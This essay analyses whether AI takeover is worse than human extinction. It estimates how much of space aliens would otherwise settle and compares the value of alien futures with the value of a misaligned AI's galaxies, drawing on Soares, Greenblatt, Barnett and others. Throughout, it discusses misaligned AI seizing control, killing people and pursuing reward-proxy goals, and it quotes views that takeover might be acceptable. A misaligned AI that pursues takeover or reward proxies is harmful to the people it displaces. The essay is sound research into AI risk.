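Their model has three parameters. They estimate the first, the number of hard steps, from Earth's history. When all the hard steps happen to be completed in time, they tend to be evenly spaced, with a similar gap between the last step and the deadline. Complex life can survive on Earth for about another 1.1 billion years, which suggests about 4 steps. Life took only about 0.4 billion years to appear, which suggests about 12. They use 6 as a cautious middle value. They estimate the second parameter, how often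 expanding civilizations arise, by treating today as a typical date for one to begin.

The third parameter is expansion speed, which they infer from the fact that we see no aliens. If civilizations expanded slowly, their territory would cover patches of our sky often much larger than the full moon. If they expand at close to the speed of light, they arrive soon after the light that would reveal them. Anyone who could see them would probably already be inside their territory, so observers like us mostly see nothing.

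With these values, expanding civilizations control 40–50% of the universe now, and each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. In Hanson and colleagues' simulations, civilizations fill all the space by the end, which implies a recovered share, *s*, close to 1, though they do not calculate it.

The existence of the hard steps is disputed. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) uses the history of life and Earth's surface environment to argue that something like humans was a more predictable outcome than the model allows. This makes civilizations seem more common, but it also weakens the argument from earliness. Without several hard steps, long-lived planets lose most of their advantage in producing civilizations, so our early appearance needs less explanation.

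### Why the same evidence can leave us alone

The Center on Long-Term Risk's model, which builds on Hanson's, gives very different results depending on the rule used to reason about our existence. Under SIA, the chance that we are alone in the observable universe is below 0.1% for all three starting estimates. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), it ranges from 64% for the starting estimate with the fewest hard steps to 95% for the one with the most.

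Hanson's argument also relies on SSA, yet the same rule leads to an almost full universe in one model and a probably empty one in the other. The Center on Long-Term Risk traces the difference to the class of observers we compare ourselves with. When Hanson and colleagues infer several hard steps from Earth's history, they in effect compare us with civilizations on planets that stay habitable for about as long as Earth. But when they conclude that we are early, they compare us with all civilizations, including those on planets that last for trillions of years.

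Most of the puzzle disappears if we use either reference class consistently. We are not especially early among civilizations on planets like Earth, because star formation is winding down and such planets won't exist for much longer. We would be very unusual among all civilizations if there were many hard steps and long-lived planets were habitable. But SSA gives more weight to hypotheses that make us typical, so it counts against that combination, and we no longer need a deadline set by aliens to explain why we are early.

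This criticism seems right to me as a matter of consistency, but it doesn't rule out a crowded universe.

The result depends heavily on whether planets around small, long-lived stars can support advanced life. With broad starting estimates, and assuming that some planets stay habitable for at least 30 billion years, the chance of being alone falls to 59%. It falls to 40% if we consider only that we are not inside alien territory, and not that we also see none elsewhere. However, SSA makes such long-lived habitable planets much less probable. In one test, it raised the chance that no planet stays habitable for more than 10 billion years from a starting estimate of 0.3% to 55%. Finding out whether planets around red dwarfs, the smallest and longest-lived stars, can support complex life would therefore change *s* a good deal under SSA but very little under SIA.

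Sandberg and colleagues also find a substantial chance that we are alone, without giving extra weight to universes with more observers. They put it at 38% before accounting for the lack of any sign of aliens, and at between 39% and 85% afterward. The low estimate accounts only for a search of 1,000 nearby stars that finds nothing. The high estimate accounts for nobody having settled our part of the galaxy, and assumes that a long-lived civilization would have done so. If the high estimate is right, *s* is unlikely to be much above 0.15, although the Drake equation covers only civilizations that exist now, and others could still arise in time to use the space.

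### Counting the choices of copies

The *Civ-Saturation Hypothesis* is that spacefaring civilizations will claim most resources whether or not one comes from Earth. In a later essay in the series that quoted MacAskill and Ord, the best guess is that aliens would recover 84% of the resources an Earth-origin civilization would have used, and the conservative figure is the 64% from the simulation. Both figures assume that people should count the choices of their exact copies. The essay finds the hypothesis mostly false under purely causal decision theory, which counts only what one's own choice causes.

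In a large enough universe, every arrangement of matter recurs somewhere, so every person has exact copies. The Center on Long-Term Risk cites an estimate that the nearest copy of any given person is about 10^(10^29) metres away. A copy in the same state of mind makes the same choice, so someone deciding whether to work on preventing extinction is in a sense deciding for all their copies.

An example with two equally probable universes shows why this changes *s* so much. The sparse universe has one civilization exactly like ours, which would get 100 galaxies that aliens would never reach. The crowded universe has 1,000 such civilizations, too far apart to meet one another. Each would get 10 galaxies, and aliens would take 9 of them if it failed.

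Someone who counts only their own civilization expects it to get 50 galaxies from the sparse case and 5 from the crowded one, after allowing for the 50% chance of each. Aliens would recover 4.5 of those 55 galaxies, so *s* is 8%. Someone who counts all the copies expects 50 galaxies from the sparse case and 5,000 from the crowded one. Aliens would recover 4,500 of those 5,050, so *s* is 89%. The assumptions about aliens are the same in both calculations, but the second person is choosing for many more civilizations in the crowded universe, so that universe accounts for nearly all the expected galaxies.

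A causal decision theorist who accepts SIA would also get 89%, because SIA makes the crowded universe 1,000 times as probable as the sparse one. Decision theory therefore makes a large difference only to people who reject SIA. The result also depends on ethics. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, someone who counts copies but wants to raise average rather than total well-being should act as though we are probably alone. In a crowded universe, anything Earth does has little effect on the average.

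The essay argues that people who are unsure whether copies count should mostly act as if copies do count, because there may be so many of them. It concedes that this is not fully rigorous. The argument requires a common scale for the stakes under two different decision theories, and on that scale even a very small credence that copies count would determine the conclusion. The 84% is also less reliable than its two digits suggest, because it comes from measuring areas on a graph in the Center on Long-Term Risk's work.

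A reasonable value for *s* is between 0.5 and 0.9 for people who accept SIA or count their copies, and probably below 0.5 for people who do neither. MacAskill's 90% falls in the first range and Ord's view that we are more likely to be alone falls in the second, though their reasons may be different. Someone who can't decide could use 0.5, but would need to check that their conclusion also holds at 0.1 and 0.9. At 0.1, displacement barely affects the comparison between takeover and extinction, even if the aliens are as good as humans.

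### What an empty sky rules out

All these estimates assume that we would have noticed expanding aliens, at least if they had reached our galaxy. Ivliev points out that most searches have looked for conspicuous aliens. A survey with the WISE infrared telescope found no obvious cases of galaxies in which a civilization was turning much of the starlight into waste heat. That is evidence against civilizations that use most of a galaxy's energy, but not against small, dormant probes.

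If quiet expansion is common, the correction for an empty sky is too strong, and the universe could be more crowded than it suggests. That could raise *s*, but it could also mean that aliens already hold much of the space Earth's AI would try to take. Hanson and colleagues consider a milder possibility, in which alien territory looks only slightly different from unsettled space and we haven't learned to recognise it. In that case, their estimate of the aliens' speed would no longer hold, and astronomers might find faint circular borders in the sky.

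Silence from nearby stars is even weaker evidence. Spahn and Teufl (2026), in *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, model the rates at which life arises, evolves, dies out or reaches a space age, along with the distance at which we could detect it. They conclude that if Earth's history is typical, we should expect no contact. This helps explain the silence, but we can infer little about *s* from it, because civilizations that stay near home and fade away would leave other galaxies empty no matter how many of them there were.

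### Late arrivals and dying stars

Aliens who eventually settled a galaxy might get much less out of it than a civilization from Earth would have, because they would arrive later. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of ways to detect alien technology, describes a model by S. Jay Olson in which the nearest expanding civilizations are on the order of a billion light-years away. At 80% of the speed of light, aliens starting from that distance would need at least 1.25 billion years to reach the Milky Way, about an eighth of the lifetime of a star like the sun. The wait would be shorter if they were already on their way.

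Hanson and colleagues estimate when an expanding civilization from Earth would meet its first neighbour. With six hard steps and expansion at half the speed of light, the middle half of their results falls between 0.5 and 2.2 billion years from now. With twelve steps and expansion at three-quarters of the speed of light, that range is 0.2 to 0.9 billion years. If nothing left Earth, the neighbours would have to cover the whole distance and would take roughly twice as long to get here.

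The wait could be much longer in an emptier universe. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes one possible world that a total utilitarian who counts copies should give a lot of weight. It has about 150 expanding civilizations per volume the size of the observable universe, and the median time before one becomes visible from Earth is 20 billion years. The sun and most stars like it will have burned out by then. A civilization that began expanding 10 billion years from now could reach only 15% of the volume available to us, according to the work behind the 2019 simulation.

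The essay on the Civ-Saturation Hypothesis makes a rough allowance for these losses. Its guess is that delays could range from zero, at the border between two civilizations, to 40 billion years or more. How much is lost during a delay depends on where the useful energy is. Stars like the sun last about 10 billion years, but red dwarfs can last for trillions, and the universe contains about seven times as much energy in free hydrogen and helium as in stars. The essay assigns a 30% chance to a serious loss of about 20% and treats the loss as negligible otherwise. The average loss is then 6%, which lowers the 84% to 79%.

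That is probably too small if the value comes mainly from sunlike stars, and too large if advanced civilizations would get their energy elsewhere. Either way, the displacement argument should use the share of usable resources that aliens would recover, which may be well below their share of galaxies.

### Another civilization from Earth

If humanity went extinct, Earth should remain habitable for complex life for another billion years or so, so there may be time for another intelligent species to evolve and settle space. According to Ord's figures, a delay of 100 million years would put only about 2% of the galaxies out of reach, although nearby aliens could settle more of them in the meantime.

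The chance that another technological species would evolve on Earth after humanity depends on which evolutionary steps were hard. If the origin of life or of complex cells was hard but the later steps were easy, any animals that outlived humanity would already have passed the hard steps. If the step from clever animals to a technological species was hard, a repeat is unlikely, because a hard step is defined as one that usually takes longer than a planet stays habitable. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* presents a case for predictable evolution, which makes a successor more plausible. The chance also depends on how humanity ended. An engineered disease that killed only people would leave other primates alive, whereas a catastrophe that wiped out most large animals would set evolution back much further.

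Suppose there is a 30% chance that, after humans go extinct, another species from Earth evolves and expands into space, ignoring the small loss from the delay. If aliens would settle 64% of the space anyway, this possibility raises the expected share that is eventually used to 75%. If aliens would settle only 10%, it raises the share to 37%. A successor therefore matters most if we are alone or nearly alone, because most of the space humanity would have settled would then go either to another species from Earth or to nobody.

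The successor might do better or worse with the space than humans, and might lose control of an AI of its own. But an AI that seized Earth and used it for raw materials would deny the successor any chance to settle that space, and would also take the aliens' share.

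## Why evolved aliens might use the space better

Losing the aliens' share of space matters only if they would have done something worthwhile with it. Nobody has observed aliens or a superintelligent AI, so the case for preferring the aliens rests on guesses about how each would come to have its goals. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, made this case in detail in 2022.

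Soares ranks four possible futures for the reachable region. In the best, people build superintelligent AI and aim it at what they would want on reflection. In the second, humans stay "unboosted", meaning they somehow never build superintelligence or greatly enhance their own minds. In the third, a random alien species that has aligned its own AI gets the region, and in the worst, a misaligned AI from Earth does. Based on what he calls a vague intuition, Soares expects value to drop by a large factor at each step, even after excluding aliens who are sadists or who would turn everything into something like paperclips.

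### The odds behind the ranking

Soares's colleague Rob Bensinger asked him how likely seven outcomes were in each of the four futures. A *strong utopia* achieves at least 95% of the region's potential value. A *weak utopia* achieves less but is at least as good as filling the region with glorious civilizations of ordinary humans. A *pretty good* outcome is at least as good as filling it with lives like those of fairly happy people in 2022. Two "meh" outcomes, one with a lot of conscious experience and one with little or none, are worse than pretty good but no worse than empty space. A *weak dystopia* is worse than empty space, and a *strong dystopia* is about as bad as is physically possible. Soares gives strong dystopia a probability of about zero in all four.

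The table combines the three good outcomes into one row and the two dystopias into another.

| Outcome | Aligned AI | Unboosted humans who keep control | Aliens | Misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretty good or better | about 100% | 85% | 39% | 10% |
| Meh, with a lot of consciousness | about 0 | 7% | 28% | about 0 |
| Meh, with little or no consciousness | about 0 | 7% | 28% | 90% |
| Worse than empty space | about 0 | 1% | 6% | about 0 |

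Soares describes his numbers as rough and unstable, and the figures for aliens are rougher still because they are worked out backwards from his overall odds. He gave unboosted humans only a 20% chance of keeping the region, with a 50% chance of losing it to evolved aliens and a 30% chance of losing it to an AI that aliens had built. Across all three possibilities, he put the odds of a meh outcome without consciousness at 14 in 33, or 42%. Humans who keep control account for about 1 percentage point of that, and the alien-built AI accounts for 27 points if it behaves like a misaligned AI from Earth. That leaves 14 points for the evolved aliens, who hold the region half the time, so the probability in their column is 28%. The other rows are calculated the same way. They also count Soares's 10% for AI futures better than nothing as at least pretty good, which may make the AI look better than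 it should.

By these odds, takeover is worse than extinction only if aliens would settle more than about a quarter of the space. If everything in the top row is equally good, everything in the two meh rows is worth nothing, and we ignore the dystopias, then aliens are 3.9 times as good as the AI per unit of space. Takeover is then worse if *s* is above 1/3.9, or 26%. People who accept the self-indication assumption or count their copies should expect *s* to be above 26%. Someone who thinks we are probably alone could accept all of Soares's odds and still prefer takeover to extinction.

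The odds also limit how much displacement can matter. If *s* is 0.64 and the top row is worth as much as an aligned human future, preventing a takeover is worth 1.2 times as much as preventing extinction. The ratio is 2.8 if aliens are as good as humans and the AI's galaxies are worthless. If a good alien or AI future is worth only a hundredth of an aligned human one, which is closer to the drops Soares has in mind, the ratio is barely above 1. Takeover is still worse than extinction, but nearly all of the loss from takeover is the human future, which extinction also destroys.

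The essay series that proposed the Civ-Saturation Hypothesis rates aliens far higher, with a speculative guess that other spacefaring civilizations would produce 95% to 99% as much value per unit of resources as ours. One reason is that nobody can predict the value of any of these civilizations with much confidence, which brings our estimates for them closer together. But that follows only if we have no reason to favor one civilization over another. We have a specific reason to expect human-run galaxies to contain more of what humans value, and great uncertainty about everything else doesn't cancel it.

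### What evolution and training leave behind

Soares ranks aliens above a misaligned AI mainly because evolution would have shaped them too. Evolution selects for creatures whose descendants persist, but the creatures mostly want other things, such as food, friends, status and the safety of their children. Soares calls desires like these shatterings of the original target. Aliens would have different desires, but because a similar process produced them, he expects more of them to care about at least some things that we would vaguely recognize.

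Unlike evolution, developers racing to build a powerful AI select for whatever makes the system smarter soonest. The AI would also end up with a mix of separate drives instead of that single target. Those drives would come from doing well at tasks that seemed to require intelligence, and Soares thinks they are less likely than evolved drives to include anything good.

Evolution and AI training also build minds differently. A human genome has about 3 billion letters, while a brain has about 100 trillion connections, so genes can't specify each connection and have to supply rough drives and a way of learning instead. AI training adjusts the connections directly, so it has no such bottleneck. Aliens are also more likely than an AI to have gone through a period when they had to get along in societies.

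If evolution helps, developers could try to imitate it by putting many AIs in a simulated world and rewarding those that proliferate. Soares expects this to achieve almost nothing, because AI and biological brains have very different architectures and the developers would get many details of the simulated world wrong. But this reply weakens his own premise, because if a careful imitation of evolution would miss the relevant features, evolution on another planet, with different chemistry and a different history, might miss them too. Soares accepts that humans and aliens may have almost no values in common. He also finds a lot of overlap between them plausible, but not between humans and a misaligned AI.

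How rare kindness is among evolved species also depends on how many factors produced it in humans. If it came from a single accident, humans could easily be a rare exception. Some critics point out that a long list of causes makes this less likely, provided that their effects add up. If there are ten independent factors and each species has an even chance of having each one, about 89% of species will have between three and seven of them, so most will be moderately kind. But if kindness requires all ten, only one species in 1,024 will be kind at all. The critics also think that AI training could produce kindness, which would narrow the gap between AIs and aliens.

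Soares's explanation of human kindness suggests that our concern for people outside our families required three things to happen together. Our ancestors' success depended on such people, they weren't clever enough to calculate what each favour would bring them, and they developed technology before natural selection had time to make them more selective about whom they cared for. He expects many aliens to trade with us grudgingly but kill us if we were weaker, and a smaller number to be friendly.

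### Galaxies full of one thing

Soares also expects a misaligned AI to do something simple and uniform with its galaxies. In the version of the paperclip example he quotes, the AI's goal is a by-product of messy training, perhaps something that once had to do with a reward counter on a computer chip. A tiny molecule shaped roughly like a paperclip happens to satisfy that goal most efficiently, so the AI makes as many as it can. The example is often misunderstood as being about an AI that someone asked to run a paperclip factory.

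Aliens could fill the universe with vats of their own genes, which would be a simple way to satisfy evolution's target. Humans have no wish to do this, but Soares isn't sure whether that is typical of evolved creatures or a matter of luck.

More variety wouldn't necessarily make the AI's galaxies better. In *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, a page on the website for their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that burns humans and young alien civilizations for fuel and then fills galaxy after galaxy with puppet shows. The puppets are vaguely human in shape and no two say the same things, but nobody is watching. The AI never had feelings, and it had itself taken apart long ago because keeping itself running was not the most efficient way to get more shows.

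A character in the same story points out that humans would seem just as single-minded to something that wanted only titanium cubes. Humans would fill galaxy after galaxy with happy civilizations and never spare one for cubes. So uniformity can't be the whole problem with the AI's future. The puppet shows seem bleak mainly because no conscious being is watching them, which makes consciousness more important to the argument than uniformity.

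### Whether anyone is there to experience it

Soares uses *sentient* and *conscious* interchangeably to mean having subjective experience. He gives odds of 1:2 or 1:3 that many advanced alien species are sentient rather than few, a probability of 25% to 33%. Those odds assume that his picture of consciousness contains no huge mistakes, and he puts the chance of such a mistake at about one in four. The overall probability could therefore be from 19% to 50%, depending on how likely widespread sentience is if he is wrong.

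He expects consciousness to be much rarer in AI. He is 90% confident that if someone made hundreds of random, unrelated superintelligences, fewer than 1% of them would be conscious. The other 10% covers the possibility that he is wrong, in which case nearly all of them might be. So the chance that any particular AI is conscious could be as high as 11%, even though he expects almost none to be.

To show that power doesn't require consciousness, Soares imagines a time machine that performs random actions and rewinds time unless the universe ends up full of paperclips. An observer would see the machine build factories and spacecraft and survive every attack, because it rewinds any history in which it fails. It would seem to plan and defend itself, but it would steer the future without thinking. The example applies less well to real AIs, which can't rewind time and have to get their results by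 modelling the world and planning. Those activities could be what gives rise to experience.

In another of his examples, about how people recognize minds, what matters morally is silently telling yourself "I sneezed" after sneezing. Someone who saw a dog sneeze might conclude that it had done this too, since dogs and humans sneeze for the same ancestral reasons, but those reasons explain only the sneeze. Similarly, an alien that flinches from damage might have none of the further processes that make pain matter in humans. People also see minds too readily, even in stick figures, so a strong feeling that something is conscious is poor evidence that it is.

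These examples make it reasonable to doubt that every intelligent creature is conscious, but they don't explain why evolved creatures should be conscious more often than AIs. Soares attributes human consciousness to accidents in our evolutionary history, including at least one faulty mental shortcut. He thinks such accidents are more likely to recur in evolution than in training aimed only at intelligence. He acknowledges that his probabilities depend on a partial theory of consciousness that he doesn't set out, so readers can't easily check them. Someone who thinks that any sufficiently complex planner has experiences should expect both aliens and AIs to be conscious, and so wouldn't have this reason to prefer the aliens.

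A conscious AI might still fill space with things that feel nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares argue on the If Anyone Builds It website that even a sentient superintelligence would probably not want a universe full of flourishing sentient minds. Soares wrote in 2022 that aliens who evolved consciousness are far more likely to have goals that involve it. If that is right, being conscious would affect what aliens build more than it would affect what an AI builds.

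### Four kinds of alien

Soares divides aliens by whether they are conscious and by whether they turn galaxies into something worthwhile. He calls those who make something worthwhile *brethren*, even if they like completely different things from us. He calls the others *squiggle maximizers*, after the molecular squiggles he uses as an example instead of paperclips. Many species would fall between the two.

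| | Conscious | Not conscious |
|---|---|---|
| **Brethren** | Sentient aliens who make something worthwhile (third most common) | Aliens without feelings who make something worthwhile (most common) |
| **Squiggle maximizers** | Sentient aliens who make something worthless (least common) | Aliens without feelings who make something worthless (second most common) |

Soares thinks that people might, on reflection, strongly prefer a universe of evolved creatures going about their lives to an empty one, even if none of the creatures felt anything. His example is a species of unfeeling crystals that are fascinating to talk to and have an amazing history and a very weird culture. Meeting them might make the future better even though humans would end up with less space.

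The value of the aliens' galaxies can depend heavily on whether the crystals count. Suppose 60% of species are brethren, 30% are conscious, and the two traits are independent. Someone who values the work of all brethren would find 60% of alien civilizations worthwhile, while someone who values only the work of conscious brethren would find 18% worthwhile. If worthwhile galaxies are all equally good and the rest are worth nothing, *a* is less than a third as high for the second person.

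If sentience mattered even less than Soares allows, the AI's galaxies would be harder to dismiss too, so the aliens' advantage wouldn't necessarily grow. The puppet shows are intricate and endlessly varied, and the main complaint about them is that nobody experiences them. That is equally true of the crystals' civilization. The crystals do have a history, pursue projects and can hold a conversation, whereas the puppets only perform, but the same could be true of an AI. If we set sentience aside, nearly all of the case for aliens rests on their goals being more like ours.

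### Ant-queens and devoted parents

Soares himself imagines the hardest case for that premise, a species of ant-people who would happily murder humans and lay eggs in their corpses, and who trade with us only because we are too well defended. He is fond of them anyway, and guesses that their galaxies would be better than empty ones of the same size, especially if the queens can feel anything. He suggests that they might care about their young in ways that faintly resemble human values. But he suspects he would take a small amount of badly implemented human fun over a great deal of what the ant-queen wants.

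Soares therefore expects little of such aliens, and even that may be too optimistic. A species might love its own kin and nobody else. Its devoted parents fill a galaxy with a billion relatives, whose lives are worth 10 points each, and use 100 billion workers from outside the family, whose lives are slightly bad, at −0.5 each. The relatives add 10 billion points and the workers subtract 50 billion, so a galaxy of paperclips would have been better. If machines that feel nothing do the work instead, the same parents produce one of the better alien galaxies. The shared-evolution argument gives us reason to expect their love for their children, but that love doesn't settle whether *a* is positive.

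Soares accepts that overlap makes very bad outcomes more likely as well as very good ones, and he expects the best and worst alien galaxies to come from conscious species. He guesses that the overlap helps on balance and that sadistic aliens are fairly rare, but he points out that humans are sentient and sometimes sadistic.

Yudkowsky sounded gloomier when the programmer George Hotz asked him in a debate about aliens arriving on Earth. He said he might give them a 5% chance of being nice if he knew nothing else about them. That is compatible with most aliens being brethren in Soares's sense, because aliens who would kill us without remorse might still make galaxies wonderful for themselves.

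Aliens might also care about the right things in the wrong proportions, which could still be far better than caring about only one of them. Suppose a good galaxy needs both friendship and discovery, and we calculate its value by multiplying the shares of resources spent on each and taking the square root. An even split scores 0.5. Aliens who spend 99% on discovery and 1% on friendship score about 0.1, a fifth as much, and an AI that cares about only one of the two scores zero. If the value is instead the sum of the two shares, the proportions make no difference, and an AI that cares about only one would do as well as anyone.

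Soares leans towards the first view. He thinks a good future has to meet many separate demands, so a civilization can lose most of the value by missing a few of them. Aliens who value the right goods in strange proportions could also end up leaving some out. If they always preferred a little more discovery to a little more friendship, however much discovery they already had, they would put everything into discovery and score zero as well. So the overlap helps most if aliens, like people, value each addition to a good less the more of it they already have.

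### Whether the ranking is parochial

Putting human values above a random alien's can look like prejudice. The If Anyone Builds It website quotes an account in which Larry Page, a Google co-founder, called Elon Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life. It also quotes Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, who asked whether it would be so bad if AIs took over and killed us all. If people ought to welcome minds unlike their own, it seems odd to call a galaxy worse because humans don't run it.

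Soares replies that welcoming strange minds is itself a human value. People can care about all sentient beings even if nobody else in the universe does, just as a citizen of a country can reject nationalism. He calls this concern *cosmopolitan*, and he doesn't think it requires neutrality between all goals. A cosmopolitan should be happier for a friendly and diverse alien species to get a galaxy than for a paperclip maximizer to get it. If the ant-people were about to wipe out a weaker species on one of their planets, a cosmopolitan would try to protect the victims, preferably by making a deal, but shouldn't compromise with the ant-people by caring less about the victims.

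Yudkowsky and Soares describe a cosmic version of the paradox of tolerance, in which a society that tolerates everything may lose its tolerance to those who have none. Most possible minds don't value diversity, so giving one of them control of a region probably means no other perspective will ever exist there. Yudkowsky and Soares would be open to creating a few such minds someday, with safeguards, as part of a varied civilization.

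Soares also denies that any standard of value exists outside all minds. In his example, if a pile of sand happened to spell out a set of values in Morse code, that would be no reason to adopt them. Moral realists think such a standard does exist, because some things are good whatever anyone values. Their view favors the aliens only if advanced aliens tend to discover what is good and act on it, and misaligned AIs don't.

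Soares appeals to roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. A reader who tried to fill in the same table of odds gave up, partly because it was unclear whose values to use. Another commenter suggested that readers use their own idea of what is good, and predicted that extrapolating one person's values in this way would give the same answers as extrapolating everyone's. If that prediction is wrong, two people could agree on every fact about aliens and still fill in the table differently.

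The choice of standard affects the comparison between humans and aliens more than the comparison between aliens and a misaligned AI. A standard based on human reflection gives humans an advantage over aliens, and an alien philosopher could use the same method to rank its own species first. Neither the aliens nor the AI has that advantage over the other. Someone who cared only about pleasure and pain, wherever they occur, might rank a galaxy of contented ant nests above a human one, but would still have to ask whether the ants or the AI's creations were more likely to feel anything, and whether those feelings would be pleasant.

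## Why the displaced aliens might do no better

Soares argues for the aliens by comparing a species that kept control of its future with an AI that took control from people. But the civilization that would otherwise have settled our galaxies could itself be a misaligned AI that destroyed its makers, or the winner of a contest to expand in which kindness was a handicap. Even aliens who stayed in control might have less in common with people than a machine that learned from human writing does, or just enough in common to do harm that an indifferent machine wouldn't do.

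### Aliens who lost control to their own AI

The value of the aliens' use of space, *a*, averages over civilizations that kept control and civilizations that lost it. Let *c* be the value per unit of space when aliens are in control, and *b* the value when an AI of their own has replaced them. If *q* is the alien success rate, then

*a* = *q·c* + (1 − *q*)·*b*.

Soares makes what he calls a wild guess that a third of technologically advanced species accidentally destroy themselves with misaligned AI. That makes *q* two thirds if AIs that replace their makers expand as often as species that keep control. Suppose aliens in control get 0.3 times as much value from space as an aligned human future would, and any misaligned AI's galaxies are worth nothing. Then *a* is 0.2. With *s* at 0.64, takeover does 0.13 more harm than extinction, compared with 0.19 if aliens never lost control. Preventing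 a takeover is worth 1.15 times as much as preventing extinction, down from 1.24.

Soares's one third is a failure rate among all species, whereas *q* covers only civilizations that spread through space. If every species that keeps control expands, but only half of the AIs that replace their makers do, *q* rises to 80%. If every such AI expands, but only half of the species that keep control do, *q* falls to 50%. The lower figure is a real possibility because ambitious AIs are probably more likely to take over.

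### Why aliens would succeed where people fail

On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares put a high probability on superintelligence killing everyone if development continues on its current path. Suppose the chance is 95% and typical of species at our stage. Then *q* is 5%, and the extra harm of takeover in the example shrinks from 0.13 to 0.01. People who think humanity will almost certainly fail should therefore expect an AI from Earth to take galaxies mostly from other misaligned AIs, unless they have some reason to think aliens would succeed.

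Soares's general sense is that alignment is hard, but not so hard that most species would fail, though he admits that he doesn't have much of an argument for this. A fair number of them might be smarter than humans, think more coherently or cooperate better by the time they reach our level of technology. A species with a hive mind would have no rivals at home, so it wouldn't need to rush.

Such a species could also spend a million years on alignment and still reach nearly every galaxy it could have reached by rushing. But the same is true of humans, who are rushing because companies and countries compete with one another. If nearly all intelligent species are divided in this way, few will develop AI slowly, even though they would lose very little by doing so.

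Soares says he would be inclined to guess a failure rate lower than one third if the only evolved species we have seen didn't look so determined to destroy itself. One case can matter a good deal when there are no others. If every success rate between 0 and 1 seemed equally likely beforehand, one observed failure would lower the expected success rate from a half to a third. Someone who favoured high rates, and expected two thirds, might drop to a half. Humanity hasn't failed yet, so the evidence today is weaker than this. But the question of how bad a takeover would be is about worlds where one has happened, and in those worlds humanity has failed.

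The answer can change a lot if failures on Earth and elsewhere are correlated. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy, in which case 90% of species succeed, or hard, in which case 10% do. The average success rate is 50%. But if Earth fails, the chance that alignment is hard rises to 90%, and the expected success rate among aliens drops to 18%. In the running example, the extra harm of takeover then falls from 0.096 to 0.035. So the displacement argument is weakest in the worlds where takeovers are most common. It is somewhat stronger if humans fail for reasons peculiar to them, such as an arms race between two governments that happened to distrust each other.

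### An heir to human writing

Even aliens who keep control would have had to arrive at anything like human values independently, whereas developers train AIs on human writing and then try to align them. Barnett (2023) told the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in *What is the current most representative EA AI x-risk argument?*, that this seems a much more reliable way to get values like ours. Barnett compared preferring aliens to AIs with preferring aliens to our genetically engineered descendants. The aliens might also have engineered themselves, or built AIs, until they bore little resemblance to anything evolution produced.

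Greenblatt suggested that aliens would achieve 50% to 90% of the value of human control and that AIs that take over would achieve 10% to 30%. The table applies these ranges with *s* at 0.64. Its last column assumes that a third of the aliens lose control to AIs that would achieve as much value as Earth's.

| Aliens in control (*c*) | Misaligned AI (*m*) | Extra harm of takeover if no aliens lose control | Extra harm if a third do |
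|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.02 | −0.02 |

Greenblatt's numbers mostly support the displacement argument, but in the bottom row even a modest rate of alien failure reverses it. If alien-built AIs were worth less to us than Earth's AI because they had learned from alien writing, the values in the last column would be even lower.

Barnett's figures for AI aren't much higher. Taking an aligned AI built immediately as 100%, Barnett put an unaligned one at 15%, or 25% if it arrived a century later. This scale differs slightly from Greenblatt's. It gives an aligned AI built in a century only 50%, because the people and communities Barnett values most would be gone. Even so, the two seem to disagree mainly about aliens. Greenblatt's preference for aliens rests partly on fairness: aliens are in roughly the same position as us, so people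 should be fairly willing to trade places with them. Greenblatt also gives less weight to human values that seem to depend on accidents of evolution. Greenblatt had spent about one day on the question, and guessed that the people worth deferring to had together spent less than three years of full-time work on it.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, guessed in 2018 that unaligned AI would recover about 25% of the value lost by failing to build an aligned one, and thought that more reflection could move the figure to zero or to above 90%. If the AI's galaxies are worth 0.25, takeover is worse than extinction only if the aliens' galaxies are worth more than 0.39 on average. Christiano was more sympathetic to unaligned AI than many colleagues, but warned against thinking of AIs as our children. He thought they could just as well resemble the corporations we create, in which case an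 automated PepsiCo might spread through the universe maximizing its own strange version of profit.

The economist Robin Hanson, whose model of expanding aliens appears above, thinks of AIs as descendants and sees no particular reason to rate our values far above theirs. A reader of his blog objected that AIs might have nothing that deserves to be called values, and gave the example of a world where automated factories build self-driving cars after the last human has died.

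In a later essay, *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Barnett suggested that people rate AI futures low largely because they picture a paperclip maximizer, and a Twitter poll seemed to support this. Barnett also thinks unaligned AIs will probably be conscious, since leading theories tie consciousness to ways of processing information that machines could share, and since AIs will learn from human culture and, as robots, from the physical world. Soares expects nearly the opposite, that almost none of them would be conscious.

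Greenblatt replied that the essay mostly missed the considerations that matter to utilitarians who care about the scale of the future. One of these, which Christiano had raised in 2018, is that an AI's preferences probably matter much more than its experiences. If an AI wants a lot of some object, and the object happens to be conscious and enjoy itself, the galaxy will contain some happiness, but it may be only a tiny fraction of what was possible, because nobody is trying to produce happiness. If deliberate effort would produce a thousand times as much, the by-product is worth 0.001. This lowers the score of a conscious AI, and equally the score of conscious aliens who are trying to do something other than produce happiness.

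### What a model learns from people

Training on human writing teaches an AI what people value, but the AI may not come to value the same things. *Why would we expect the first thing to be so hard compared* offers a reason for the difference. Rewarding correct answers tends to fix bad reasoning, because bad reasoning causes errors in many subjects at once. But the same rewards do nothing to make an AI care about human welfare, since it can be excellent at astrophysics without caring.

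In the puppet show story on the If Anyone Builds It website, the AI starts out as a system trained to predict text, which is why its puppets talk and look vaguely human. Human data has influenced what the AI makes in every galaxy, but the AI makes nothing that people care about.

Training could give an AI drives closer to ours than that. *ASI will likely be misaligned* lists possible goals for a superintelligent AI, mostly following the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. The AI might adopt all or part of its written instructions. It might care about whatever measure its training rewarded, about things that went along with reward in training but lead to different behavior outside it, or about acting like an AI in science fiction. These goals imply very different values of *m*. An AI that adopted most of its written instructions might fill space with something people would be glad of, while one that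 still aimed for a high score in a training scheme that no longer existed would fill it with whatever scored well.

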